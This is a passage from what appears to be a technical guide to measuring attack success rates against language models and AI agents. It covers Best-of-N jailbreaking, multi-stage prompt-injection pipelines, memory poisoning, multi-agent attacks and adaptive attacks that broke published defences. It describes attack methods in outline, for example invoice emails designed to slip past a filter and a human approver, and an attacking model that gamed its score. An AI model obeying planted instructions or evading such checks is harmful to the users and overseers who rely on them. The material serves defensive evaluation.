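If an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time on average across scenarios, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries on a scenario succeeds averages at most 63 percent. It reaches that limit only when every scenario is equally vulnerable, so testers have to repeat attacks on each scenario to find the actual figure.

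Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, show how misleading the single-try rate can be. They tested two defences for the open model Gemma-2-9B on 100 harmful requests, with 100 tries at each. Having the model assess a request before answering it stopped 99.8 percent of individual tries. Using a separate classifier stopped 95.6 percent, so it let through about 20 times as many. But the attacker eventually succeeded on 12 requests with self-assessment and 10 with the classifier. If the successes had been spread evenly over all the requests, the formula would predict about 18 and 99. The classifier's result was far below the prediction because its failures were concentrated on those 10 requests.

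Testers don't have to run a separate experiment for every N. If they made M tries at a request and k succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of those tries includes a success is exactly

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 100 tries, for example, ten tries have a 19 percent chance of including at least one. Averaging this over all the requests gives an estimate of ASR@N.

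Repeated tries are only informative if they differ. Zhang and colleagues found that in an early version of their own experiment, one attack had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off, so the 100 tries amounted to one. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request as a simple check, though a defence that always returns the same refusal will also produce identical responses.

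Comparisons between attacks can be meaningless if the attacks get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The first had 392 tries at each request, while the second had one. With 392 tries, even a 1 percent chance per try gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests with no jailbreak to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its output set to be highly random, and a judge counted 83 percent of the requests as successful. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88 percent on the same requests and model, though with a different judge.

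The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of tries grows. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), random changes to the text succeeded less often against GPT-4.1-mini on the first try than a specially trained attack model did, but more often when each had 15 tries.

Repeated tries also matter for agents. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran using AgentDojo. Repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 percent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, which uses CAISI's former name. Hofer and colleagues ran an automated attacker against GPT-5 on 80 pairs of tasks. Its injections worked 4.7 percent of the time on average,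 but over four attempts to develop an injection, it succeeded at least once on 30 percent of the pairs. Another version of the attacker had almost the same average, 4.5 percent, but succeeded at least once on only about 14 percent of the pairs. Each attempt was a search that could try dozens of wordings, so four attempts allow many more tries than sending four emails would.

### The Best-of-N power law

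*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of repeated tries. The researchers' program made random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, sent it to a model, and repeated this until the model complied or the tries ran out. They used 159 requests and checked every apparent success by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, complied with 0.6 percent of the unaltered requests when asked once. The attack succeeded on 41 percent of the requests within 100 tries and 78 percent within 10,000.

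The results appeared to follow a power law,

−log(ASR@N) = aN⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the final rates, after up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. If such a law held generally, a developer could run a cheap test and calculate the risk from a much more persistent attacker.

Feng and colleagues offer an explanation that assumes the chances pᵢ vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After a large number of tries N, the share of requests still unbroken is then proportional to N⁻ᵅ. The constant α is smaller when more requests have chances close to zero and so are very hard to break. If 40 percent remain unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.5, the predicted share still unbroken after 1,000 tries is 40 × (100/1,000)⁰·⁵, or about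 13 percent. Using 100 tries per request, their best method predicted the success rate within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. Biroli attacked five open models with up to 10,000 tries per request and found that the exponent drifts as N grows. Biroli's model assumes a distribution with fewer extremely resistant requests than a beta distribution has. Under this model, the unbroken share falls increasingly faster than a fixed power law predicts, so a forecast from a small test would make the system look safer than it is. This fits the 2024 results, where forecasts of attack success were consistently too low for the models that attackers broke most often.

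Biroli's evidence has limits too. The models had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, which an outsider can't do. A smaller set of tests with altered characters supported the same account. For now, there is reasonable support for forecasting to ten times as many tries, but a developer can't safely assume that the exponent stays constant over millions of tries.

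All of these formulas also assume that the tries are independent, which isn't true when an attacker learns from each failure. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a program that kept revising its prompts achieved 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 at the first step, and later steps added fewer and fewer.

False positives also build up over repeated tries. If a judge mistakes 1 percent of harmless responses for harmful ones, and its errors are independent, then 100 harmless responses have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false "success". *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N benefited from such errors more than other attacks did. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes. Hughes and colleagues' manual review guards against this, but many testers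 don't have time to read thousands of responses. Collecting several flagged responses for each request, rather than stopping at the first, is a precaution that takes less work.

### Staying safe on every run

The owner of a workflow often wants to know how likely it is to stay safe every time. The pass^k score estimates the chance that k runs of the same task all go well. If a tester ran a task n times and c of the runs were safe, the estimate that Aleksandrov and colleagues use is

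pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose the accounts assistant behaves safely in 9 out of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 126 of them leave out the unsafe run, so the five-run score is 126/252, or 0.5. The assistant therefore has an estimated 50 percent chance of behaving safely in all of five runs, even though it was safe in 90 percent of the individual runs.

Raising 0.9 to the fifth power would give 0.59 instead. That would be correct if 90 percent were the exact long-run rate, but a rate measured in only ten runs is uncertain, and this shortcut overestimates the result on average. The formula with combinations does not have this bias if the runs are independent.

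When every run is an attack and a run counts as safe if the attack fails, 1 − pass^k equals the rate of attack success within k tries. The two scores measure different things if runs can fail for other reasons. Many benchmarks use pass^k to measure ordinary reliability, so an innocent mistake by the agent also counts as a failure.

Aleksandrov and colleagues also show that the score depends on whether the test includes a user. They compared agents working alone with agents that exchanged messages with a simulated user, who could sometimes take actions too. Across 14 models, the attack success rate rose from 26.9 to 41.1 percent with the user. Several conditions changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused the increase. Still, testing without a user could make an agent that deals with customers look safer than it is.

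### What it means when no attack succeeds

A test in which every attack fails doesn't establish that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is 1 percent, 300 independent trials will all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the tester can't rule out a rate of nearly 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. More generally, no successes in n trials allows a true rate of up to about 3/n, so a claim of less than 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 trials without a success. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly more cautious calculation, under which no successes in 100 trials still allows a rate of 3.6 percent.

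These limits assume independent trials, and many tests have fewer of those than they seem to. If a tester runs ten scenarios 30 times each, the 300 runs measure robustness well in those ten scenarios but are weak evidence about any others. AgentDojo's 949 cases likewise come from 97 user tasks and 35 injection tasks. An agent that is vulnerable to one kind of injection may fail in dozens of cases, so a margin of error calculated as if all 949 were independent will be too narrow.

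The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test, not those of a more skilled or better informed attacker.

### False alarms and base rates

A detector can perform well in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in use, because real attacks are rare. Suppose the accounts assistant receives 10,000 documents, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 90 percent of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones:

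| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of the roughly 109 alerts, about 8 percent, are real. If a tester had used equal numbers of malicious and harmless documents, 99 percent of the same detector's alerts would have been real.

Reducing false alarms can raise the share of alerts that are real more than catching more attacks does. With perfect detection and the same 1 percent false alarm rate, about 9 percent of alerts would be real. With 90 percent detection and a false alarm rate of only 0.1 percent, 47 percent would be. This matters if a person reviews the alerts, because a reviewer who has dismissed ten false ones in a row may dismiss the next one too.

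Small false positive rates also add up within a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless documents to complete a job, and the detector has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 18 percent of jobs will trigger at least one false alarm. If the workflow stops whenever that happens, those legitimate jobs will go unfinished.

### What a reported rate has to include

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what a test should measure before comparing any rates. An ASR is hard to interpret without six pieces of information:

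- Attacker: what the attacker knew and could change, and whether they designed the attacks for this particular system.
- Goal: what counted as success, such as a completed payment to the wrong account rather than a promise to make one.
- Budget: how many tries, queries or searches the attacker had for each scenario, and whether one success was enough.
- Judge: who or what decided that an attack had worked, with its error rates for this system and this type of attack.
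- Denominator: whether the rate is a share of tries, requests or pairs of tasks, how many there were, and how many were independent.
- Utility: how many legitimate tasks the system completed with and without attacks, and how often it blocked harmless inputs.

A complete result for the accounts assistant might read as follows. Testers who knew the assistant's standing instructions but had no passwords wrote 300 different invoice emails meant to divert a payment, and sent up to 100 versions of each. According to payment records, 6 of the 300 eventually worked, or 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.9 to 4.3 percent. The assistant correctly paid 94 percent of genuine invoices when there were no attacks and 91 percent during attacks. Its detector blocked 1 percent of harmless emails.

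## How is a whole pipeline measured?

An attack on a workflow usually has to get past several stages. Testers can measure how often attacks get past each stage and how often they get past all of them, called the end-to-end success rate. Testing each component separately doesn't reveal the end-to-end rate, because the attacks that reach a late stage have already passed the earlier ones, and an attacker can write a single message designed to get past every stage.

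### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a fraudster sends the accounts assistant a $12,000 invoice with a planted instruction to pay a new account. The email has to pass the filter, the model has to obey the instruction, and the human approver has to sign. The chance of all three is

P(theft) = P(passes filter) × P(model obeys | passed filter) × P(approver signs | passed filter and model obeyed),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second and third rates are conditional, so they cover only the attacks that got through the earlier stages. With invented figures, 1,000 ordinary attacks and 1,000 attacks designed for all three stages might go as follows:

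| | Ordinary attacks | Designed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pass the filter | 100 (10%) | 900 (90%) |
| Model obeys | 20 (20% of those) | 540 (60% of those) |
| Approver signs | 6 (30% of those) | 432 (80% of those) |
| End-to-end rate | 0.6% | 43% |

The designed email reads like routine correspondence, with a plausible reason for the new account and a request that the model leave the change out of its summary. It passes the filter nine times as often as the ordinary email, and the later rates roughly triple. Because the rates multiply, the end-to-end rate is 72 times as high.

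Multiplying the components' success rates gives the end-to-end rate only if each rate is measured on attacks that got past the earlier components. Suppose a tester tries the same 1,000 emails on each component separately and finds that 10 percent fool the filter, 20 percent fool the model and 30 percent fool the approver. The end-to-end rate for those emails could be anywhere from zero, if none that fool the filter also fool the model, to 10 percent, if all that fool the filter also fool the model and the approver. Other emails could succeed more often. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that an existing jailbreak method never beat a model protected by input and output filters, while an attack built for the whole pipeline succeeded on 71 percent of harmful requests, even though it did worse than the existing method against the unprotected model.

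An attacker can also take a shorter route by keeping the payment below $10,000, where no approval is needed. With the same figures, ordinary attacks using a $9,999 invoice would succeed 2 percent of the time and designed ones 54 percent. A tester should report the success rate for each route separately, because an average over invoices of all sizes would hide the weakest route.

Late stages are hard to measure because few attacks reach them. Of the 1,000 ordinary emails, only 20 lead to a request for approval. If the approver signs 6 of those requests, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent.

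A tester can collect more data by starting from the late stage. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) does this for agents in AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. Its method replays a recorded run up to the first step where the planted text appears in the agent's context, checks that the rebuilt prompt exactly matches the original, and then lets the agent continue from there several times. The share of continuations in which the agent complies estimates the conditional rate for that situation. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. To get an end-to-end rate, the tester still has to measure how often attacks reach that point.

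### Starting too late or stopping too early

Many tests begin with the attack already in the model's input. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, criticise tests that plant text in a user's latest email and then have the user ask about that email, which makes retrieval certain. With natural questions and 11 standard document collections, ordinary planted text was never retrieved, while text designed to be retrieved for a particular question was retrieved nearly every time. In one workflow using GPT-4o, a single email containing such text led to the theft of secret keys in about 80 percent of trials. A test that skips retrieval therefore exaggerates the threat greatly for careless attackers but hardly at all for skilled ones.

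Other tests stop at the first sign that an attack is working. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on nine simulated websites, using programs to check both whether the agent clicked on planted content and whether the attacker's goal was in effect at the end. Agents clicked in 52.4 percent of runs with malicious pop-ups, but the attacks succeeded in only 17.1 percent. Counting clicks as successes would have roughly tripled the measured success rate, but recording them is still useful because they exposed the agent to more of the attacker's content in about half the runs.

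If the agent undid the harm by the end of the run, the attack did not count as successful, but a separate check recorded it. This rule makes sense for a changed account setting, but an agent can't undo the leak of a password.

Low capability can look like resistance here too. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that following an attacker's instruction may be too much work for an agent, so it adds an attack that requires only clicking a link to an external website. If an agent clicks the link but fails to complete longer attacks, its low end-to-end attack success rate is poor evidence that a more capable successor would resist them.

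Attacks also have more stages to measure than they used to. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides known incidents and demonstrations into steps and finds that attacks have grown from two or three steps in 2023 to as many as five.

### Measuring an attack across two sessions

Memory poisoning needs two measurements because the agent saves the attacker's text in one session and acts on it in another. The June 2026 study *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* built a benchmark of 3,240 cases to test both. In the first session, the agent does an ordinary task that involves poisoned material, and the testers search its memory for the attacker's instruction. In the second, a user asks a related question, and the testers check whether the response follows the instruction. A language model judges both results.

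The study calls the share of attacks that reach memory the attack success rate. This is easy to misread, since in most agent benchmarks that term means the attacker achieved the final goal. Its second measure, the retrieval success rate, is the share of successful writes that later affect the agent's behaviour. The end-to-end rate is therefore

share written to memory × share of those with a later effect.

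The study tested two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Multiplying the published rates for each type of attack gives the "both" columns below, in percent:

| Attack | HERMES: written | Later effect | Both | OpenClaw: written | Later effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember something | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 |
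| Instruction that waits for a common reply from the user | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| Claim repeated until the agent's own summary includes it | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| Plausible false fact | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| False record of a past success | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
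| Average | 66.7 | 64.7 | 42.7 | 34.3 | 17.4 | 5.3 |

Multiplying each agent's average rates gives nearly the same results, 43 percent for HERMES and 6 percent for OpenClaw. The study also reports averages over both agents, 50.5 and 41.1 percent, but their product is about 21 percent, far from either agent's result.

Ranking the attacks by write rate alone would also give the wrong order. Repeated claims reached HERMES's memory most often, but instructions that took effect only after a reply succeeded more often overall.

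HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and automatically loads its saved memory at the start of each session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. OpenClaw's later-effect rate of 17.4 percent therefore depends on both how often the agent finds the poisoned note and how often it then follows it. The published rates don't show which step usually fails. This matters to developers because an agent that rarely searches its memory could become much easier to attack after an update that makes it search more often.

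The second session always included a question related to the poisoned note, so the results don't show how often a note would affect an ordinary session. But a note that stays in memory for months has many chances to come up.

The study's tests of detectors show how adding a stage can change which attack works best. PromptArmor, a detector based on a large language model, caught 84.4 percent of attacks with recognisable wording (the kind in the first three rows of the table) but only 42.5 percent of less obvious ones. If the attacks it misses are as likely to work as those it catches, adding it would reduce average success against HERMES from 56 to about 9 percent for the recognisable attacks, and from 30 to about 17 percent for the others. An attacker who knew about the detector would switch to the less obvious kind.

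### Pipelines with several agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's output becomes another's input. In August 2026, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, reported attacks on a pipeline of ten agents that plan a task, research it, write code, review the results and produce an answer. They ran the same pipeline with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, on a stated 20 tasks with three versions of each attack:

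| Attack | What counted as success | Success rate across models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a retrieved page | The content passes through at least two handovers without a warning | 61–72% |
| False results or approvals from other agents | The coordinating agent accepts them without checking | 79–83% |
| False signals that the task is complete | The pipeline follows less than half of its plan | 81–86% |
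| Impostor in place of a legitimate agent | Later agents accept and forward its output | 76–78% |

Attack success was one of four metrics. The second was task accuracy, which was 80 percent without an attack and fell under every attack. The third was the recovery rate, or how often the pipeline corrected itself after a successful attack, which never exceeded 22 percent. The fourth was hop count, the number of handovers that the attacker's content passed through. It was four to six for the first two attacks in the table but less than two for false completion signals, because these end the run early. A low hop count doesn't necessarily mean that the pipeline contained the attack.

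Bappy and colleagues found that attack success rates varied more between attack types than between models, and concluded that vulnerability is a property of the pipeline's architecture. Their figures are hard to reconcile. They report a maximum difference of seven percentage points between models, but their range for the first attack spans 11. They also describe that attack as the most effective, though it has the lowest success rates. Their total of 1,080 attack runs fits 30 tasks, not 20.

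Even with more consistent figures, the study couldn't support its conclusion, because it tested only one architecture and can't show how a different arrangement of agents would change the results. Each attack also had its own definition of success, so some of the variation between attack types may come from the definitions. With 60 to 90 runs for each combination of model and attack, the margin of error is about eight to ten points either way, too large to establish that the models are equally vulnerable. The paper supports its claim with a formula for attack success that doesn't include the model. Omitting the model assumes that it has no effect, but the formula gives the chance that a message between agents breaks a security rule, and the model writes those messages.

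*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, April 2026) provides better evidence because it varied the architecture, comparing 13 arrangements of agents using up to six models. The attacker was a malicious user, so the results may not apply to prompt injection. For each harmful request, the team recorded whether the system refused while planning, refused during execution, took some harmful action or completed the whole task.

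On browser tasks, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10 percent of the harmful requests. A coordinator with two specialist agents completed 38 percent, while four specialists that communicated directly with each other completed 7 percent. The coordinator design probably completed more because it gives each specialist a small step that looks harmless, while agents that see the whole request can recognise its purpose. This design also did slightly better than the single agent on legitimate tasks, so someone choosing between the two on ordinary performance would have picked the more dangerous one.

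The effect of architecture depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser requests in any arrangement of roles, while Qwen3-VL completed 9 percent working alone and 40 percent with two specialists. The effect also varied by task, since the riskiest arrangement for browser tasks was not the riskiest for coding. A company therefore has to test its own combination of model, task and architecture.

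None of these success rates shows how many agents an attack affects. Several of the same researchers propose a measure of this in a September paper, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*. A language-model judge gives each agent a compromise score Cᵢ, which is 0 if the agent refused the attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps without carrying them out, and 1 if it took harmful action. For n agents,

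propagation depth = (C₁ + … + Cₙ) / n.

If one of five agents takes harmful action, two only plan to and two refuse, the depth is 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if four agents planned harmful steps and none acted, so the framework also reports whether any agent took harmful action. Depth gives every agent equal weight, so if an attack on a ten-agent pipeline affects only the agent that can send money, the depth is just 0.1.

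### Results by point of entry

A single score for a workflow can also hide where attackers get in. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, an October benchmark, group attacks by where they enter a system that uses the Model Context Protocol to connect a model to its tools. They kept the surrounding software the same and tested nine models on 125 scenarios, three times each:

| Point of entry | Attack types | Average success | Range across models |
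|---|---|---|---|
| The user's task and the files it uses | 4 | 58.3% | 33.3–76.7% |
| Client software that connects the model to tools | 7 | 67.7% | 37.1–98.1% |
| Tools and the servers that provide them | 11 | 62.5% | 44.2–73.9% |
| The network connection | 3 | 71.4% | 60.0–80.0% |

The averages depend on which attacks the benchmark includes, so they don't show that network connections are generally the weakest point. One of the three network attacks, which redirects the connection to a tool server, worked every time on every model because the connection isn't visible to the model. A better model wouldn't help against this attack, so the developer has to secure the connection.

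For the other attacks, the choice of model often mattered a lot. The overall attack success rate ranged from 44.3 percent against Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6 percent against Grok 4.3, which contradicts the claim by Bappy and colleagues that changing the model provides only marginal protection. Success rates varied even more by attack type, from 0.7 to 100 percent, which supports that part of their finding.

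Scoring for 15 of the 25 attack types relied at least partly on a language-model judge. When a second judge scored the same runs, the rate for the small open model Llama-3.2 fell from 74.1 to 50.5 percent. Most other models' rates changed by less, and Claude Opus 4.7 still did best and Grok 4.3 worst. At least one scoring rule is also questionable. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to list the available tools three times and report any changes. The attack can count as successful if the agent's output shows dangerous new tools, even though an honest answer would also show them.

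Huang and colleagues found that attack success against newer models depended very much on where the attack entered. For every type of web attack, GPT-6.1 Sol clicked on planted web content in at most 5.4 percent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3 percent. When the attacker added text to the user's own instructions, attacks succeeded about a third of the time against both models.

Birhan and colleagues also tested two scanners, one that checks the user's task and one that checks tool descriptions and results. On a subset of eight attack types and four models, attacks succeeded 80.6 percent of the time without scanning, 50.6 percent with the first scanner and 53.8 percent with the second. If the scanners worked independently, using both should give

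80.6 × (50.6 / 80.6) × (53.8 / 80.6) ≈ 34 percent.

The actual figure was 41.2 percent. Each scanner alone stopped every attack that used mismatched tool descriptions, so adding the other didn't help against those attacks, and neither could stop the redirected connection. Each setup had only 160 runs, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but the overlap is clear in the results for individual attacks.

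### Finding the weak stage

An end-to-end test measures how often attacks succeed, but two workflows with the same score can need different repairs. Suppose a second version of the accounts assistant has no filter, but its model obeys only 2 percent of planted instructions. If the approver still signs 30 percent of the resulting requests, the end-to-end rate is 0.6 percent, the same as the original version's rate against ordinary attacks. If attackers then find wording that makes either model obey 60 percent of the time, and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 1.8 percent with the filter and 18 percent without it.

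Component tests can locate such a weakness. The company can record where each attack stops, then change one stage and repeat the test. For example, it could show the approver the original email instead of the model's summary. If the approver then signs 5 percent of the fraudulent payments instead of 30 percent, the summary is probably the main problem.

End-to-end tests can catch failures that occur only when components interact. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies attacks that combine a trigger in the user's request with a tampered template inside another agent. A test of either part alone could miss these attacks.

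Ordinary upgrades can create problems of this kind too. Suppose the company installs a new model that follows 10 percent of the planted instructions it receives, half the original rate. It also writes more convincing summaries, so the approver signs 70 percent of the fraudulent payments instead of 30 percent. The filter still misses 10 percent of attacks, so the end-to-end rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.7 percent, up from 0.6 percent. The workflow is slightly less secure, although the new model does better in a component test.

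## Why do fixed tests overstate robustness?

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand, often ones developed against other systems. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Developers can study the attacks in a static test and build a defence that stops those and little else. Researchers have repeatedly found such defences, starting with those for image classifiers.

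### Defences that hid the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a useful gradient. Some defences take that away without removing the harmful changes, which is known as gradient masking.

Suppose a classifier first rounds every brightness level in a picture to the nearest multiple of 16. Changing a level from 98 to 99 doesn't affect the rounded picture, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But changing a level from 103 to 105 moves the rounded level from 96 to 112. An attacker can still fool this classifier using a method other than ordinary PGD.

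*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Their developers all claimed white-box robustness, but seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The team broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, keeping each attack within the limits the defence's developers had set.

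To attack a defence with a processing step g, such as rounding, they ran g normally to get the classifier's answer but ignored it when computing the gradient. If f is the rest of the classifier, this means using

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z) at z = g(x).

The approximation works because g(x) is close to x. Other defences altered each image at random, which made any single gradient misleading. The team handled those by averaging the gradient over many random alterations.

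Four of the seven defences fell to 0 percent accuracy when tested on their own. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not mask gradients, and it kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fail.
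- Random changes fool the classifier where gradient attacks don't.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

In each case, an attacker with more information or freedom does no better than one with less. This usually means the stronger attack isn't working properly.

### Adaptive tests can be weak too

Carlini and colleagues responded to such failures in 2019 by advising developers to try as hard as possible to break their own defences. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks to older defences.

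Developers largely took the advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when the team attacked 13 recent defences, it substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

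Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Others had optimised a score that didn't correspond to success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adding adversarial training to a new defence often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

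### How to run an adaptive test

The advice of Carlini and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues was for image classifiers, but most of it also applies to workflows:

1. State the threat model, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
2. Work out what the defence depends on. A complicated defence may rely on only one or two parts, so attack those first.
3. Run the attack with the defence switched off. If it fails there too, its failure against the defence means nothing.
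4. Attack the complete system, using a score that reflects the attacker's real goal. For the accounts assistant, that means a payment to the wrong account, not just an email that gets past the filter.
5. Find out why failed attacks failed, and change them. If gradients are useless, use a method that doesn't need them.
6. Double the number of steps or tries. If the success rate keeps rising, the search hasn't finished.
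7. Compare the results with those of weaker attacks, case by case. If a weaker attack works where the main one fails, repair the main one.
8. Count a case as broken if any attack broke it. Report the attacker's access and budget and the system's ordinary performance, and release the code.

Starting with the simplest attack helps because the reasons for its failure are easier to find. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a completely ineffective defence could still pass every item.

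### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers working on language models often neglected these lessons. They typically tested new defences against lists of known jailbreaks and injections, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 such defences. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

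They used four kinds of attacker, choosing the ones they expected to work best against each defence:

- Gradient attacks use white-box access to find words or symbols that make the desired response more likely. The team considers them unreliable for text and used them on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 such sessions per case, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.
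- The search attack keeps a pool of attack texts. One language model rewrites promising texts and another grades the results, with up to 800 queries to the target per case.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The attackers' access ranged from white-box access to seeing only the target's output. The search attack also received the filter's confidence score when it was used against a filter. The team checked successful attacks by hand, partly because automated attackers can exploit the scoring. In one case, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it.

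For defences against prompt injection in agents, the team used 80 cases from AgentDojo. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
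| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The medians leave out cases that the search never broke, so they understate the effort needed against the stronger defences.

The paper's main text reports a larger increase in attack success rate for Spotlighting, from as low as 1 percent under fixed attacks to over 95 percent under adaptive ones. The detailed results show that the 1 percent came from a model already specially trained against injections. With Gemini, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack.

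Fixed tests can also make a defence look effective when the attack would have failed without it. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to the model would have had a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model 75 percent of the time.

### Why each family failed

**Prompting defences** change the text around untrusted material. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both are meant to keep the model focused on the user's task, but successful attacks got past them by presenting the malicious action as a step the task required. A third defence, RPO, adds a prompt optimised to block known jailbreaks. Attacks using reinforcement learning found new jailbreaks that worked 98 percent of the time, and the gradient attack succeeded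 96 percent of the time.

**Training defences** teach the model to resist examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search reached 96 percent. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against two other training defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. The models had learned to resist the kinds of attack in their training data, and many of the new attacks imitated messages from the system itself. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it trained.

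**Filters** are separate models meant to detect malicious text. The team tested Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Many successful attacks resembled ordinary office notices, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block many genuine notices. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it already reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74 percent to 39 percent.

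**Secret-based defences** rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to do so. The attackers found text that redefined the user's task but still let the model repeat the key.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tools' output. If the agent calls the same tools again, MELON attributes the calls to instructions in the outside text. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time without using any information about its design. An attacker who knew the design succeeded 95 percent of the time by writing instructions that applied only to the user's real task, not to summarising.

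### Eight defences for agents

Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with white-box attacks in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). They tested eight defences on agents running two small open models, using 100 cases of attempted theft or other harm, and every defence failed more than half the time.

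Their method adds an optimised string of tokens to the planted instruction. When a detector protects the agent, the string has to fool both, so the attack minimises

L = αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂,

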